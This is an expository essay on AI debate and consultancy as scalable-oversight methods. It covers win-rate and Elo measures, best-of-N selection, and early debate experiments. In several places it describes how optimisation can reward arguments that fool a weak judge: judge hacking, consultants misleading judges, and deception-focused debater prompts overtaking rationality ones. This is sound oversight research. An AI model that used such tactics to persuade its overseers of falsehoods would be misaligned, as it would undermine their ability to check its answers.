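# Whether debate lets non-expert judges tell correct from incorrect arguments under optimisation pressure

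## The claim that true arguments beat false ones

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers the supervisor cannot check. Two models argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do, and the judge picks an answer. The method depends on correct answers being easier to defend than incorrect ones. If they are, the judge will be right more often than they would be alone, and training a model to win debates will reward it for honesty.

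The problem comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train AI assistants. People score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly. This works for a recipe, but less well for a long report on public policy or scientific experiments whose reader does not understand the science, a case Julian Michael describes in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Such a reader can only reward what looks right. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that RLHF will then train models to sound truthful, whether or not they are. Researchers call the search for a remedy scalable oversight. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe its aim as letting an overseer with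 limited resources evaluate and steer a more capable system, even where the overseer could not reproduce the system's reasoning.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game for two agents and a human judge. Both agents see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, under an instruction such as rewarding whichever agent said the most useful true thing. One agent's win is the other's loss. Both agents can be copies of a single model, which improves through self-play (arguing against itself). Debate is mainly a way to produce a training signal, so after training the user can ask a question and take the opening answer without holding a debate.

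"AI safety via debate" illustrates this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, Bob proposes Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A complete case would cover every consideration for and against every destination, and this tree of arguments would be far too large to read. The debate follows only one path through the tree, but each debater chooses the points that most damage the other's case, so the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree.

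The formal version replaces the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. Working alone, H can answer the questions in the complexity class P. If one model supplies an argument x and H merely checks it, the answer is yes when some x exists with H(q, x) = 1, and this gives the larger class NP. Now add an opponent who replies with y. Alice wins only if she has an argument that survives every reply:

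∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1.

With a polynomial number of such alternations, optimal play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many lie in each half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is false too. Bob picks that half, Alice divides it again, and they repeat this until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

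Irving and colleagues rightly call these results analogies, because the results assume optimal players and a judge who applies a fixed rule without error. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later fixed one weakness in the 2018 framework, which assumed that the honest side could simulate a deterministic AI system for an exponential number of steps. The 2023 protocols let the honest side succeed with a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially many. They do not establish what a fallible judge finds convincing.

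Whether debate works for a non-expert judge depends on whether, as Irving and colleagues claim, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They add that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. One might expect it to hold because a lie has to fit with everything else that is true. Suppose that the agents can see a photograph of a cat and the judge cannot. Alice says that a certain small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims that the animal is a dog, cannot admit to an eye there, so he says that it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each reply commits Bob to a further claim, until the dispute depends on one pixel that Alice can reveal. In its post on the proposal, OpenAI described the same intuition in terms of evidence, writing that an image is more likely to contain pixels that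 convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie.

Irving and colleagues hope that, if the claim is true, both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at any Nash equilibrium of the game, where neither agent could do better by changing its strategy alone. Even that would not make the whole exchange safe. Holland and colleagues observe that an agent with the correct answer still chooses which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order, and can use that freedom to plant other ideas in the judge's mind.

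The 2018 paper also discusses the worry that training a very capable system to be convincing sounds like training it to deceive. Rewarding both agents when both are honest would make the game less adversarial, but nobody can define honesty in advance in a form that a reward could use. Two agents with a shared reward could also settle on lies that agree with each other. The game therefore stays adversarial, and its safety depends on the opponent, because training will reward any falsehood that the opponent cannot convince the judge is false.

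### The protocols, with one question

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reproduces arguments about a science-fiction story in which Ildwar Gorb, who says he comes from an Earth-like planet, wants a job from the narrator, Corrigan. An invented question about the story is "What does Corrigan think of Gorb when they meet?" The correct answer is that he thinks Gorb is a human impostor, and the plausible wrong answer is that he thinks Gorb is a real alien but has no use for him. The arguing models have the story and the judge does not, but the models may quote from it, and software checks each quotation against the text. Corrigan's description of Gorb's pitch as "an Earthman posing as an alien to get a job" almost settles the question, while "Good-by, Mr. Gorb" fits either answer.

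In **debate**, the experimenters assign one answer to each of two models and give them nearly identical instructions. In Khan and colleagues' version, both models write at the same time in each round, after seeing the earlier rounds. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge reads the transcript and chooses an answer. The model with the wrong answer might start by citing Corrigan's goodbye as a brush-off to a tiresome applicant. Its opponent then cites the line about the Earthman. The first model has to explain that line away, perhaps as a passing suspicion, and the judge has to decide whether the explanation is any good.

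In **interactive debate**, the judge gets a turn after each round and might ask a question that both debaters see, such as whether Corrigan ever treats Gorb's home planet as real. In Michael and colleagues' version, the judge also decides when to stop and receives a small penalty for each extra round.

Michael and colleagues introduced **consultancy** as the comparison to debate. A single model, the consultant, argues for a randomly assigned answer, and the judge questions it before accepting or rejecting that answer. The consultant may write twice as much per round as a debater, so the judge gets the same amount of argument either way. A consultant defending the wrong answer will quote the passage about the goodbye and leave out the one about the Earthman. The judge can ask for evidence on the other side, but the consultant will give much the same reply whether it is hiding such evidence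 or has none.

Both protocols assign the agents fixed roles, unlike the 2018 game, in which the agents choose their answers and nobody has to lie. Irving and colleagues had already defended fixed roles for experiments, arguing that if the honest agent beats any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a model trained to optimal play will adopt it. But an experiment can only test the honest agent against the liars it has, so it can't establish that honesty would beat every possible liar.

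In **open consultancy** the model chooses which answer to argue for. A model that has understood the story will argue that Corrigan sees an impostor, and one that has misread it will argue just as strongly for the alien. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposed this arrangement even for AIs that might be scheming against their supervisors, provided that training makes their answers and justifications as convincing as possible. Khan objected that a non-expert can find a lone argument plausible whichever side it supports. He could write a believable case that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one would accept it. In debate the judge sees both cases and decides by comparing them.

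### Why the consultant is wrong half the time

Consultancy is a proxy for training on human approval (RLHF). In both, a non-expert deals with a single expert they cannot trust. An RLHF model may come to mislead people, for instance by telling them what they already believe, because doing so happens to earn approval. Consultancy sets up the misleading case on purpose, so Michael and colleagues call it a worst-case variant of RLHF.

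The random assignment also sets chance accuracy at 50% when the judge hears a single consultant. The consultant has the correct answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant, never does, or tosses a coin will be right half the time. Guessing in a debate also gives 50%, because one of the two answers is correct. Judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge's final answer is correct, can therefore rise reliably above 50% in either protocol only if the judge gets information from the exchange or already had some.

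If a consultant is right nine times out of ten, a judge who always agrees will score 90%, and that score measures the consultant's accuracy. This applies to open consultancy, where the natural baseline is the model's own accuracy. Having the consultant argue for the correct answer only half the time avoids this problem but is less realistic, because a working assistant is usually right more often than that. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, think the even split probably makes consultancy a weak baseline.

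### What a non-expert judge lacks

In *Writeup*, an account of work at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues said their aim was to get correct and helpful answers from experts when the evaluators are not experts. Evaluators can lack expertise in different ways, and a method that helps with one may not help with another.

The judge of the Gorb question does not have the story's text. This gap in knowledge is the easiest to create, since the experimenters only have to withhold the story, and because the story is fiction, the judge cannot fall back on general knowledge. The gap is also easy to close. A single quotation can be enough, and the judge can rely on it because software has checked it against the text. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story.

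Other judges may have all the material but lack the skill to follow the argument. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never seen, where one agent claims to have found the first mistake. The debate would have to narrow the dispute to a step so small that the judge could check its logic without understanding its terms. They expect this to make readers uneasy, and wonder whether an agent could slip in a statement that looks logical but contains a hidden flaw. The baseline also changes, because a judge who can see all the material can attempt the question alone, and debate has to improve on that attempt.

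A judge may also begin with a false belief. People tend to rate arguments by whether they already agree with the conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge accepts, Bob's rebuttal may rest on premises that both agents know to be true but the judge rejects. Such a judge starts out less accurate than chance. Hidden-story experiments exclude this case by design, and Michael and colleagues list it as a limitation of their own work because their judges began with no strong opinion.

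### Three questions

Discussions of whether debate "works" often run three questions together.

One question is whether judges do better with a debate than a naive judge, who answers from the question alone. This baseline is easy to beat when the story is hidden, because the naive judge is close to guessing and almost any genuine quotation gives new information. It is much harder to beat when the judge can see all the material, and reading a debate could even do harm by leading the judge to abandon a correct first impression.

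Another question is whether debate beats one-sided advice. Consultancy is the comparison because it keeps the expert and removes the opponent, so a difference between the two shows what the opponent contributes. But even a large difference may not hold for arguments of a different quality, since the liars in the experiment may have argued badly.

This section is mainly about whether either advantage survives optimisation. Optimisation pressure is any selection or training that makes arguments more convincing to a judge, whether or not they are true. It ranges from mild, such as selecting the most convincing of several drafts, to strong, such as reinforcement learning against the judge's verdicts. Such pressure improves both the correct case and the incorrect one. If it improves the correct case more, the judge becomes more accurate as the models become more persuasive, and further optimisation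 is safe. Otherwise, if the incorrect case improves more, an early advantage shrinks and may become a disadvantage.

The 2018 claim is about this situation, since it describes where training ends up. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about their own experiments. The theory offers guarantees only for debaters that have converged under training with the judge's signal, so a test that merely prompts models to argue is a proxy. Michael and colleagues allow that there may be strong dishonest strategies that their human debaters never found and that would emerge only if the debaters were under more pressure. The goal, as Michael says in his talk, is a model that training has made more accurate, and a more accurate judge does not by itself achieve that. Roger's doubt about open consultancy, in a comment on the forum post of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, applies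 directly to that goal. Even if an AI knows the right answer more often than its judge does, it is uncertain whether arguing for what it believes remains its best strategy once training rewards it for being as convincing as possible.

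## How persuasion is measured and what selection does to it

To find out whether optimisation favours correct answers, experimenters have to measure how convincing a model is overall and how much more convincing it is when it argues for the correct answer. They use several measures, and for the same verdicts, one may show the correct side's advantage growing while another shows it shrinking.

### Win rates and Elo ratings

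A model's win rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the answer it argued for. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues run each match again with the answers swapped and average the two results. Suppose model A beats model B on 85% of questions when A has the correct answers, and on 35% when B has them. A's average win rate is 60%, so A is the more persuasive model. Developers can compute this average without an answer key, so they could use it on questions they cannot answer themselves.

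When a model debates a copy of itself, the average win rate is always 50%, because one copy wins each debate and the other loses. Judge accuracy is the informative measure in self-play, and it equals the win rate of the copy arguing for the correct answer.

With many models, a win rate also depends on who played whom. Elo ratings, which come from chess, allow for this. Each model receives a score E, fitted so that the difference between two scores predicts the result of a match:

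P(model 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

A lead of 100 Elo points predicts a win rate of 64%, or odds of 1.78 to 1. The natural logarithm of those odds, the log-odds, is about 0.58. Each further 100 points adds another 0.58, so an Elo lead is the log-odds of winning in different units. A lead of 200 points predicts a win rate of 76%, and a lead of 400 predicts 91%.

Khan and colleagues also fit two ratings per model, one for matches in which it argues for the correct answer and one for matches in which it argues for the wrong answer. The first rating minus the second is the correct-incorrect gap in Elo points, which predicts judge accuracy in self-play. If a model is rated 200 points higher when arguing for the correct answer, the judge should be right in 76% of its debates against itself.

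A debater's rating applies only to the judge and opponents used to measure it. When Khan and colleagues gave the same matches to different judges, the ratings changed, and they were more spread out under stronger judges. A 100-point gap under a weak judge therefore can't be compared directly with a 100-point gap under a strong one.

They still recommend that developers tune debaters for Elo rather than judge accuracy. Models with ordinary safety training often concede when they have to defend a wrong answer. The judge then scores 100% on those questions only because the debater conceded, so the score isn't evidence that debate works. A model that concedes half its matches gets a poor Elo rating, so tuning for Elo discourages conceding.

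### Judge accuracy and its baselines

Consultancy accuracy depends on two win rates. Let c be the share of correct consultants whom the judge believes, and i the share of incorrect consultants whom the judge believes. A judge who meets a correct consultant is right with probability c, and a judge who meets an incorrect one is right with probability 1 − i. Each happens half the time, so

judge accuracy = ½c + ½(1 − i) = ½ + ½(c − i).

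If c is 90% and i is 50%, accuracy is 70%. If the judge becomes more trusting and both c and i rise by five points, accuracy is still 70%.

The formula also limits how accurate the judge can be. If consultants win 80% of the time on average, the judge can at best believe every correct consultant and 60% of the incorrect ones, which gives 70% accuracy. If consultants always win, accuracy is 50%. A plot of accuracy against the consultants' win rate must therefore come down at its right-hand end, whatever the models argue, and Khan and colleagues added that 50% end point when they fitted their trend lines. Any finding that more persuasive consultants make judges less accurate is therefore partly a result of how the two measures are calculated. Debate has no such limit, because two copies of a debater cannot both win.

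A judge who guesses at random averages 50% accuracy on evenly split questions, but some other scores for guessing depend on how often the judge accepts an answer. A commenter on the post *When does debate help a weak judge?* objects to one of these, the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. If half the answers are correct, a judge who accepts 50% of all answers at random scores 0.50, and one who accepts 90% scores 0.64. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports, avoids this problem because it averages zero for any judge who guesses.

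To compare tasks of different difficulty, experimenters often use the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (protocol accuracy − naive accuracy) / (expert accuracy − naive accuracy).

The expert judge sees everything that the debaters see. If the naive judge scores 50% and the expert 90%, a debate that brings the judge to 70% has recovered half the gap, a PGR of 50%. This ratio works well on hidden-text tasks, where the gap is wide. If the naive judge scores 85% and the expert 90%, a debate that lowers the judge's accuracy by one percentage point lowers the PGR by 20 points, so a few wrong verdicts due to chance can produce a large negative PGR.

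### Probabilities or log-odds

Suppose more optimisation makes all consultants more convincing, so that the judge believes 95% of the correct ones, up from 90%, and 60% of the incorrect ones, up from 50%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct consultants believed | 90% | 95% |
| Incorrect consultants believed | 50% | 60% |
| Gap in win rate | 40 points | 35 points |
| Gap in log-odds | 2.20 | 2.54 |
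| Gap in Elo points | 382 | 441 |
| Consultancy accuracy | 70% | 67.5% |

Optimisation favoured the truth when measured in log-odds, but not in win rates. The two scales differ because a given change in win rate produces a larger change in log-odds near 100% than near 50%. Moving from 90% to 95% more than doubles the odds, from 9:1 to 19:1, whereas moving from 50% to 60% multiplies them by only 1.5.

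Win rates are more useful to someone who has to rely on one consultant, because they show how often the judge is mistaken. The judge now wrongly dismisses five fewer out of 100 correct consultants, but wrongly believes ten more out of 100 incorrect ones. Log-odds are better suited to predicting the outcome of a debate between the two arguments. If a debate judge weighs the cases by subtracting one side's log-odds from the other's, as Elo does with ratings, accuracy in debate would rise from 90% to about 93%, even though the same change in the arguments makes consultancy worse. This prediction assumes that the strength of an argument heard alone carries over to a debate, where an opponent may refute it.

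Log-odds are also sensitive to small changes in win rate near the extremes. With 100 questions, one extra win that takes a model from 98% to 99% adds 0.70 to its log-odds, while ten extra wins that take it from 50% to 60% add only 0.41. A large gap in log-odds or Elo may therefore depend on a few verdicts about arguments that the judge almost always accepts.

### The agent score difference

Judge accuracy describes the judge, but training acts on the model that argues. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, therefore propose to measure how much more reward a model earns by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. Their agent score difference is

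ASD = log p(true) − log p(false).

Here p(true) is the judge's probability for the true answer after the model has argued for it, and p(false) is the judge's probability for the false answer after the model has argued for that one. The two come from separate runs, so they need not add up to one. If p(true) is 0.8 and p(false) is 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. In a debate between copies of the model that write simultaneously, both runs produce the same transcript, so p(false) is 1 − p(true) and the ASD becomes the judge's log-odds for the true answer.

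In open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to defend, a judge can score highly by always agreeing. When Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues let Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, choose its side, it argued for the correct answer on over 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems. The ASD handles this case well because it is zero for a judge who always agrees, since the consultant would have scored just as much by lying.

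Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also model how a reward-seeking agent would choose a side. Its probability of arguing for the truth is e^(ASD/β) / (1 + e^(ASD/β)), where β sets how random its choices are. With β = 1, the ASD of 0.29 gives 57%. As β approaches zero, the probability approaches 100% for any positive ASD. This is encouraging, but ASD is an average. A protocol can have a positive ASD overall even if lying scores higher on some questions, and a model that can distinguish those questions would learn to lie on them. The researchers suggest looking at worst-case scores in future work.

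For their results they replace logarithms, which can become infinite, with Brier scores, which use squared errors. Expanding the formula that they give leaves

ASD (Brier) = 2 × (p(true) − p(false)).

This is again the gap in win rate, doubled and expressed in the judge's probabilities. By the consultancy formula, the judge's average probability for the correct answer is then (ASD + 2)/4. The Brier version therefore ranks protocols in the same order as that average probability, provided that models argue for each side equally often, even though Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call judge accuracy the wrong metric. Their criticism applies more strongly to open consultancy, where models may argue for one side more often than the other.

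One trial used 100 school mathematics problems with invented wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini judged arguments from five agents built from three stronger 2024 models. Some of the agents had a calculator, but the judge did not.

| Protocol | ASD (Brier) | Implied average probability for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 84% to 86% |
| Naive judge | 1.24 | 81% |
| One-sided argument, no questions | 1.23 | 81% |
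| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 57% to 59% |

The judge did best with debate, though only by a few points over hearing no arguments, and did far worse with consultancy than with no help. Because one-sided arguments without a conversation caused no such drop, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues attribute it to the conversation between judge and consultant, which they think makes the judge easier to manipulate. But the instructions also differed. Consultants were told that neither the answer nor the arguments had to be correct and that their sole goal was to convince the judge. The models that wrote one-sided arguments had the debaters' instructions, which mention an opponent. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of permission to mislead.

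Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also found that more persuasive agents had a larger ASD in all four versions of debate. In consultancy, the slope of ASD against persuasiveness was positive in two versions and negative in the other two. These slopes are preliminary at best, because they come from only five agents and one judge. The slope was also positive for one-sided arguments, so the pattern did not require an opponent.

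### Best-of-N as an algorithm

Best-of-N makes a model more persuasive without training it. The experimenters sample N arguments and keep the one that a scoring model likes most. In Khan and colleagues' version, each round of a debate goes as follows:

1. The debater writes N candidate arguments, and software checks their quotations against the story.
2. The experimenters add each candidate to the transcript, together with a dummy reply in which the opponent merely asserts that it is right.
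3. A scoring model, which cannot see the story, reads this and says which answer is correct. The candidate's score is the log-probability that the scoring model gives to the debater's answer.
4. The candidate with the highest score enters the real debate, and the experimenters discard the rest.

In one published example, two candidate arguments from a debate about Corrigan and Gorb both claim that Corrigan does not see Gorb as a hero. The scoring model gave the debater's answer a probability of 99.98% after the first argument and 95.4% after the second. The difference is under five percentage points, but almost 5.8 in log-odds. Best-of-N makes the same choice on either scale because it uses only the ranking, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the difference. If developers build the reward from the judge's logits, the raw scores behind its probabilities, training will favour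 the first argument much more strongly than if the reward is the probability itself.

Because of the dummy reply, the scoring model chooses the first-round argument that sounds best unopposed, which may not be the one that best survives a rebuttal. In later rounds the transcript includes the opponent's earlier arguments, so the selection comes closer to what debate is meant to reward.

How strong is this pressure? A common yardstick is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. For each selected argument, take the logarithm of how much more probable selection has made it, then average over the selected arguments. For best-of-N the usual formula is

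KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N,

which gives 1.84 for N = 16. On a geometric average, selection has made the chosen arguments about six times as probable as they were. The divergence grows slowly, to 3.2 for N = 64 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

Many papers treated this formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two possible outputs, each with probability one half. The divergence cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69, however many samples one draws, while the formula grows without limit. The bound is tight when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice, which is normally true of a model writing hundred-word arguments about a story. They also show that the selected output gets a higher score from the scoring model than a fresh sample from the original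 model at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 94% for N = 16.

### How far selection can stand in for training

Experimenters use best-of-N as a substitute for reinforcement learning because it takes less compute. The two methods are closely related in theory. Developers who train a model by reinforcement learning usually penalise it for moving away from the original model in KL divergence. The ideal solution under this penalty multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(r/β), where r is the output's reward and β is the weight of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Best-of-N also shifts probability towards the original model's high-scoring outputs. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Mayrink Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) shows that a softened version approaches the ideal solution as the number of samples n grows, with a divergence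 that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimised language models against an imperfect reward model and checked the results with a separate "gold" model. At the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning produced less improvement than best-of-N selection, but also less damage from exploiting the reward model's errors. The relation between the imperfect score and the gold score was similar for both methods. This suggests that experiments comparing selection with training should match the two methods on the scores they reach rather than on KL divergence.

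Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, returned to this set-up with newer models. In their theory, rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and optimisation within a KL budget K can raise the average reward by at most

σ × √(2K).

The gain is also limited by what the optimiser has learned about the evaluator's preferences, and this limit grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the training data. The experiments agreed with this second limit about equally well for best-of-N and for the ideal form of reinforcement learning. But the ideal form was computed by reweighting a fixed pool of 8,192 responses per prompt, not by training a model, which the paper lists as future work.

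Training can do at least two things that best-of-N sampling cannot. First, it can move a model far from its original behaviour through many small steps. Best-of-N only finds arguments that the original model already writes occasionally, and would need over a billion samples per argument to match a KL divergence of 20. Second, a model in training can learn on one question that a trick fools the judge and then use it on every other question, while best-of-N starts afresh each time. Judge hacking, which means winning through the judge's systematic errors, should therefore be easier to learn through training than to find by sampling.

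*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) nevertheless defends selection as a preliminary test. In its nested procedure, a critic searches for the most damaging reply to each proposed answer, and the proposer keeps the answer that holds up best. The post argues that success under this procedure is necessary but not sufficient for success in training. A protocol that breaks under selection therefore gives good reason to worry about training. The post reports that best-of-10 raised accuracy by 20–40% and produced judge hacking in certain cases, though its authors expect some differences from reinforcement learning to remain.

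Selection can also act on debaters' instructions instead of their arguments. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, wrote 35 debating prompts in seven families, such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. In each of 20 generations, they held tournaments on hidden-text questions, dropped the half of each family with the lower Elo ratings, and had a language model write variants of the remaining prompts. Because the same prompt is used on many questions, this method can keep a trick from one question to the next, which best-of-N cannot do. In the run they plot, rationality prompts led for most of the contest, but deception prompts overtook them in the last two generations.

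In another run, with a 7-billion-parameter model and ten questions, Reedi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between a prompt's Elo rating and judge accuracy on test questions. The correlation covers all seven families, including one that the experimenters deliberately kept unskilled. Unskilled debaters have low ratings and give the judge little information, so they may account for much of the correlation. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether higher ratings go with more accurate judging when all the debaters are skilled.

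### A worked model

An invented example shows why the same selection can ruin consultancy but not debate. In it, each argument has a strength. A consultancy judge believes any argument with a strength above zero, while a debate judge compares the strengths of the two arguments. Strengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of +1.0 for correct arguments and −0.5 for incorrect ones.

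The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Aouad and colleagues' bound, with K = 1.84, allows at most 1.92. Best-of-16 selection raises the correct argument's average from +1.0 to +2.77 and the incorrect one's from −0.5 to +1.27, so the average margin in a debate is still 1.5. The accuracy of a judge who always picks the stronger argument would rise from 86% to about 97%, because selection removes the occasional weak argument for the correct side.

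In consultancy, before selection, the judge believed 84% of correct consultants and 31% of incorrect ones, for an accuracy of 77%. After selection, correct and incorrect arguments are both well above the judge's threshold, so the judge believes nearly every consultant and accuracy falls to 50%.

The arguments still contain the information that the consultancy judge needs. If the judge raised the threshold from zero to 2, accuracy would be 92%, higher than before selection. But the judge would have to know how strongly the arguments had been optimised, and finding the right threshold takes questions with known answers, which a supervisor of more capable systems lacks. In debate, the opponent's argument serves as the threshold, which rises automatically when both sides receive the same optimisation.

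This depends on the equal spreads. In general, best-of-16 changes the gap to

1.5 + 1.77 × (spread of correct arguments − spread of incorrect arguments).

| Spread, correct | Spread, incorrect | Correct after best-of-16 | Incorrect after best-of-16 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.77 | 1.27 | 1.50 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 3.65 | 1.27 | 2.38 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.77 | 2.15 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.77 | 3.03 | −0.27 |

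Selection gives a bigger advantage to the side whose arguments vary more in quality. That might be the correct side if a story contains a decisive quotation that the model usually misses, since 16 attempts give it more chances to find the line. It might be the incorrect side if a liar can choose among many false accounts, most of them poor and a few excellent.

The case with spreads of 1 and 1.5 is the most worrying for extrapolation. The gap falls from 1.5 without selection to 0.62 at N = 16 and about 0.25 at N = 100. By N = 500 it is negative, and the judge in a debate tends to prefer the lie. An experimenter who stopped at N = 16 or even N = 100 would correctly report that debate favoured the truth at every N tested, but the shrinking gap would be a warning that this might not hold at larger N.

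When Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to score candidate arguments, the best and worst of 16 were further apart for the incorrect debater than for the correct one. The worked model would then predict a shrinking gap between the two sides, but they found that the correct side's Elo advantage grew with persuasiveness. The scale may explain part of this. They measured the spread in probabilities, and the correct debater's candidates were often so close to 100% that they had little room to differ. The two arguments about Gorb, for example, were under five percentage points apart in probability but almost 5.8 apart in log-odds. Predicting which side selection will help would require the spreads in log-odds. The worked model also gives each argument a fixed strength, whereas a good rebuttal can weaken the argument it answers, and the model can't be used to work out how often a true rebuttal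 does this better than a false one.

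## First experiments and the obfuscated arguments problem, 2018 to 2022

### Debating with pixels and quotations

In the first debate experiment, the debaters could only choose which pixels of an image to show the judge. Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole image. One claimed the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing one nonzero pixel each until the judge had seen four or six. They could choose misleading pixels but could not misreport a pixel's value. The debater whose digit the judge scored higher won.

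The researchers trained the judge, an image classifier, to recognise digits from a few random nonzero pixels. They kept it fixed during the debates because training it together with the debaters would have required the correct answers, which debate should not need. The debaters were search programs, not trained models. Before each move, a debater tried 10,000 continuations and scored them with the judge, so both sides optimised directly against it. In the main version, the liar got nine attempts at each image, one per wrong digit, and the honest debater won only if it beat all nine.

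| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar names no digit | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

If the liar does not have to name a digit, it wins whenever the judge picks any wrong one. Under this rule, with four pixels revealed and the honest debater moving first, the honest debater won only 51.0% of the time, hardly better than the judge's accuracy on random pixels. Making the liar commit to a digit helps because the honest debater can then look for pixels that separate a 4 from a 9, for example, instead of from every other digit. Even so, the liar could often pass off a 4 as a 9 or a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues think this is probably because debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels. The honest debater therefore could not refute an 8 by showing an empty spot where an 8 would have ink.

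So correct answers can keep a large advantage under heavy optimisation, at least when every statement is a fact that the judge can rely on. But a debater who argues in words can also misdescribe or invent evidence. This left open two questions from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018): whether lying is still harder when nobody can easily check the statements, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception. Irving and colleagues had played their cat-or-dog game informally with people and found lying extremely difficult, but they left a formal experiment to future work.

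*Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) used sentences as evidence instead of pixels. Its models, called evidence agents, each receive one answer to a multiple-choice question and select the sentence in a passage that best supports it. Some agents test every sentence on a judge model and choose the most convincing one, while others learn to predict how the judge model will respond. The researchers then showed people the selected sentences for 100 questions from each of two reading tests: RACE, which has four answers per question, and DREAM, which uses dialogues and has three.

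When people saw a sentence from the most convincing agent on RACE, they chose the agent's answer 74.6% of the time if it was right and 31.1% if it was wrong. Perez and colleagues conclude that agents support right answers more easily. But most of that gap was also present among people who saw no sentence, who chose the same answers 52.5% and 15.8% of the time because they could often guess from the question. Seeing the sentence multiplied the odds of choosing the agent's answer by about 2.7 if it was right and 2.4 if it was wrong. With only 100 questions, that difference is too small to show that right answers were easier to support.

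When agents for all the answers contributed sentences to a shared pool, people read about a fifth of the passage and still did well.

| What people read | RACE | DREAM |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | 52.5% | 43.3% |
| Sentences from the best competing agents | 73.2% | 83.8% |
| Sentences that a person selected, without favouring an answer | 73.5% | 82.3% |
| Full passage | 82.3% | 93.0% |

Competition between biased agents was about as useful as neutral selection by a person. That is encouraging for debate, since a supervisor may have no neutral expert to ask.

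The comparisons between agents are less encouraging. On DREAM, agents that searched for sentences to convince a larger judge model were slightly more convincing to people overall than agents that used a smaller one. The improvement came entirely from wrong answers, which people accepted 38.7% of the time instead of 34.6%, while acceptance of right answers fell from 82.5% to 79.4%. In the competitive version, accuracy was 75.0% with the larger judge model and 83.8% with the smaller one. On RACE, the larger model gave higher accuracy, so the pattern is not consistent. Also on RACE, agents that searched directly were less convincing to people than agents that learned to predict the same judge. Perez and colleagues suggest that search may find sentences that sway one model for reasons people don't share, which would be an early case of judge hacking.

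### Adding arguments in words

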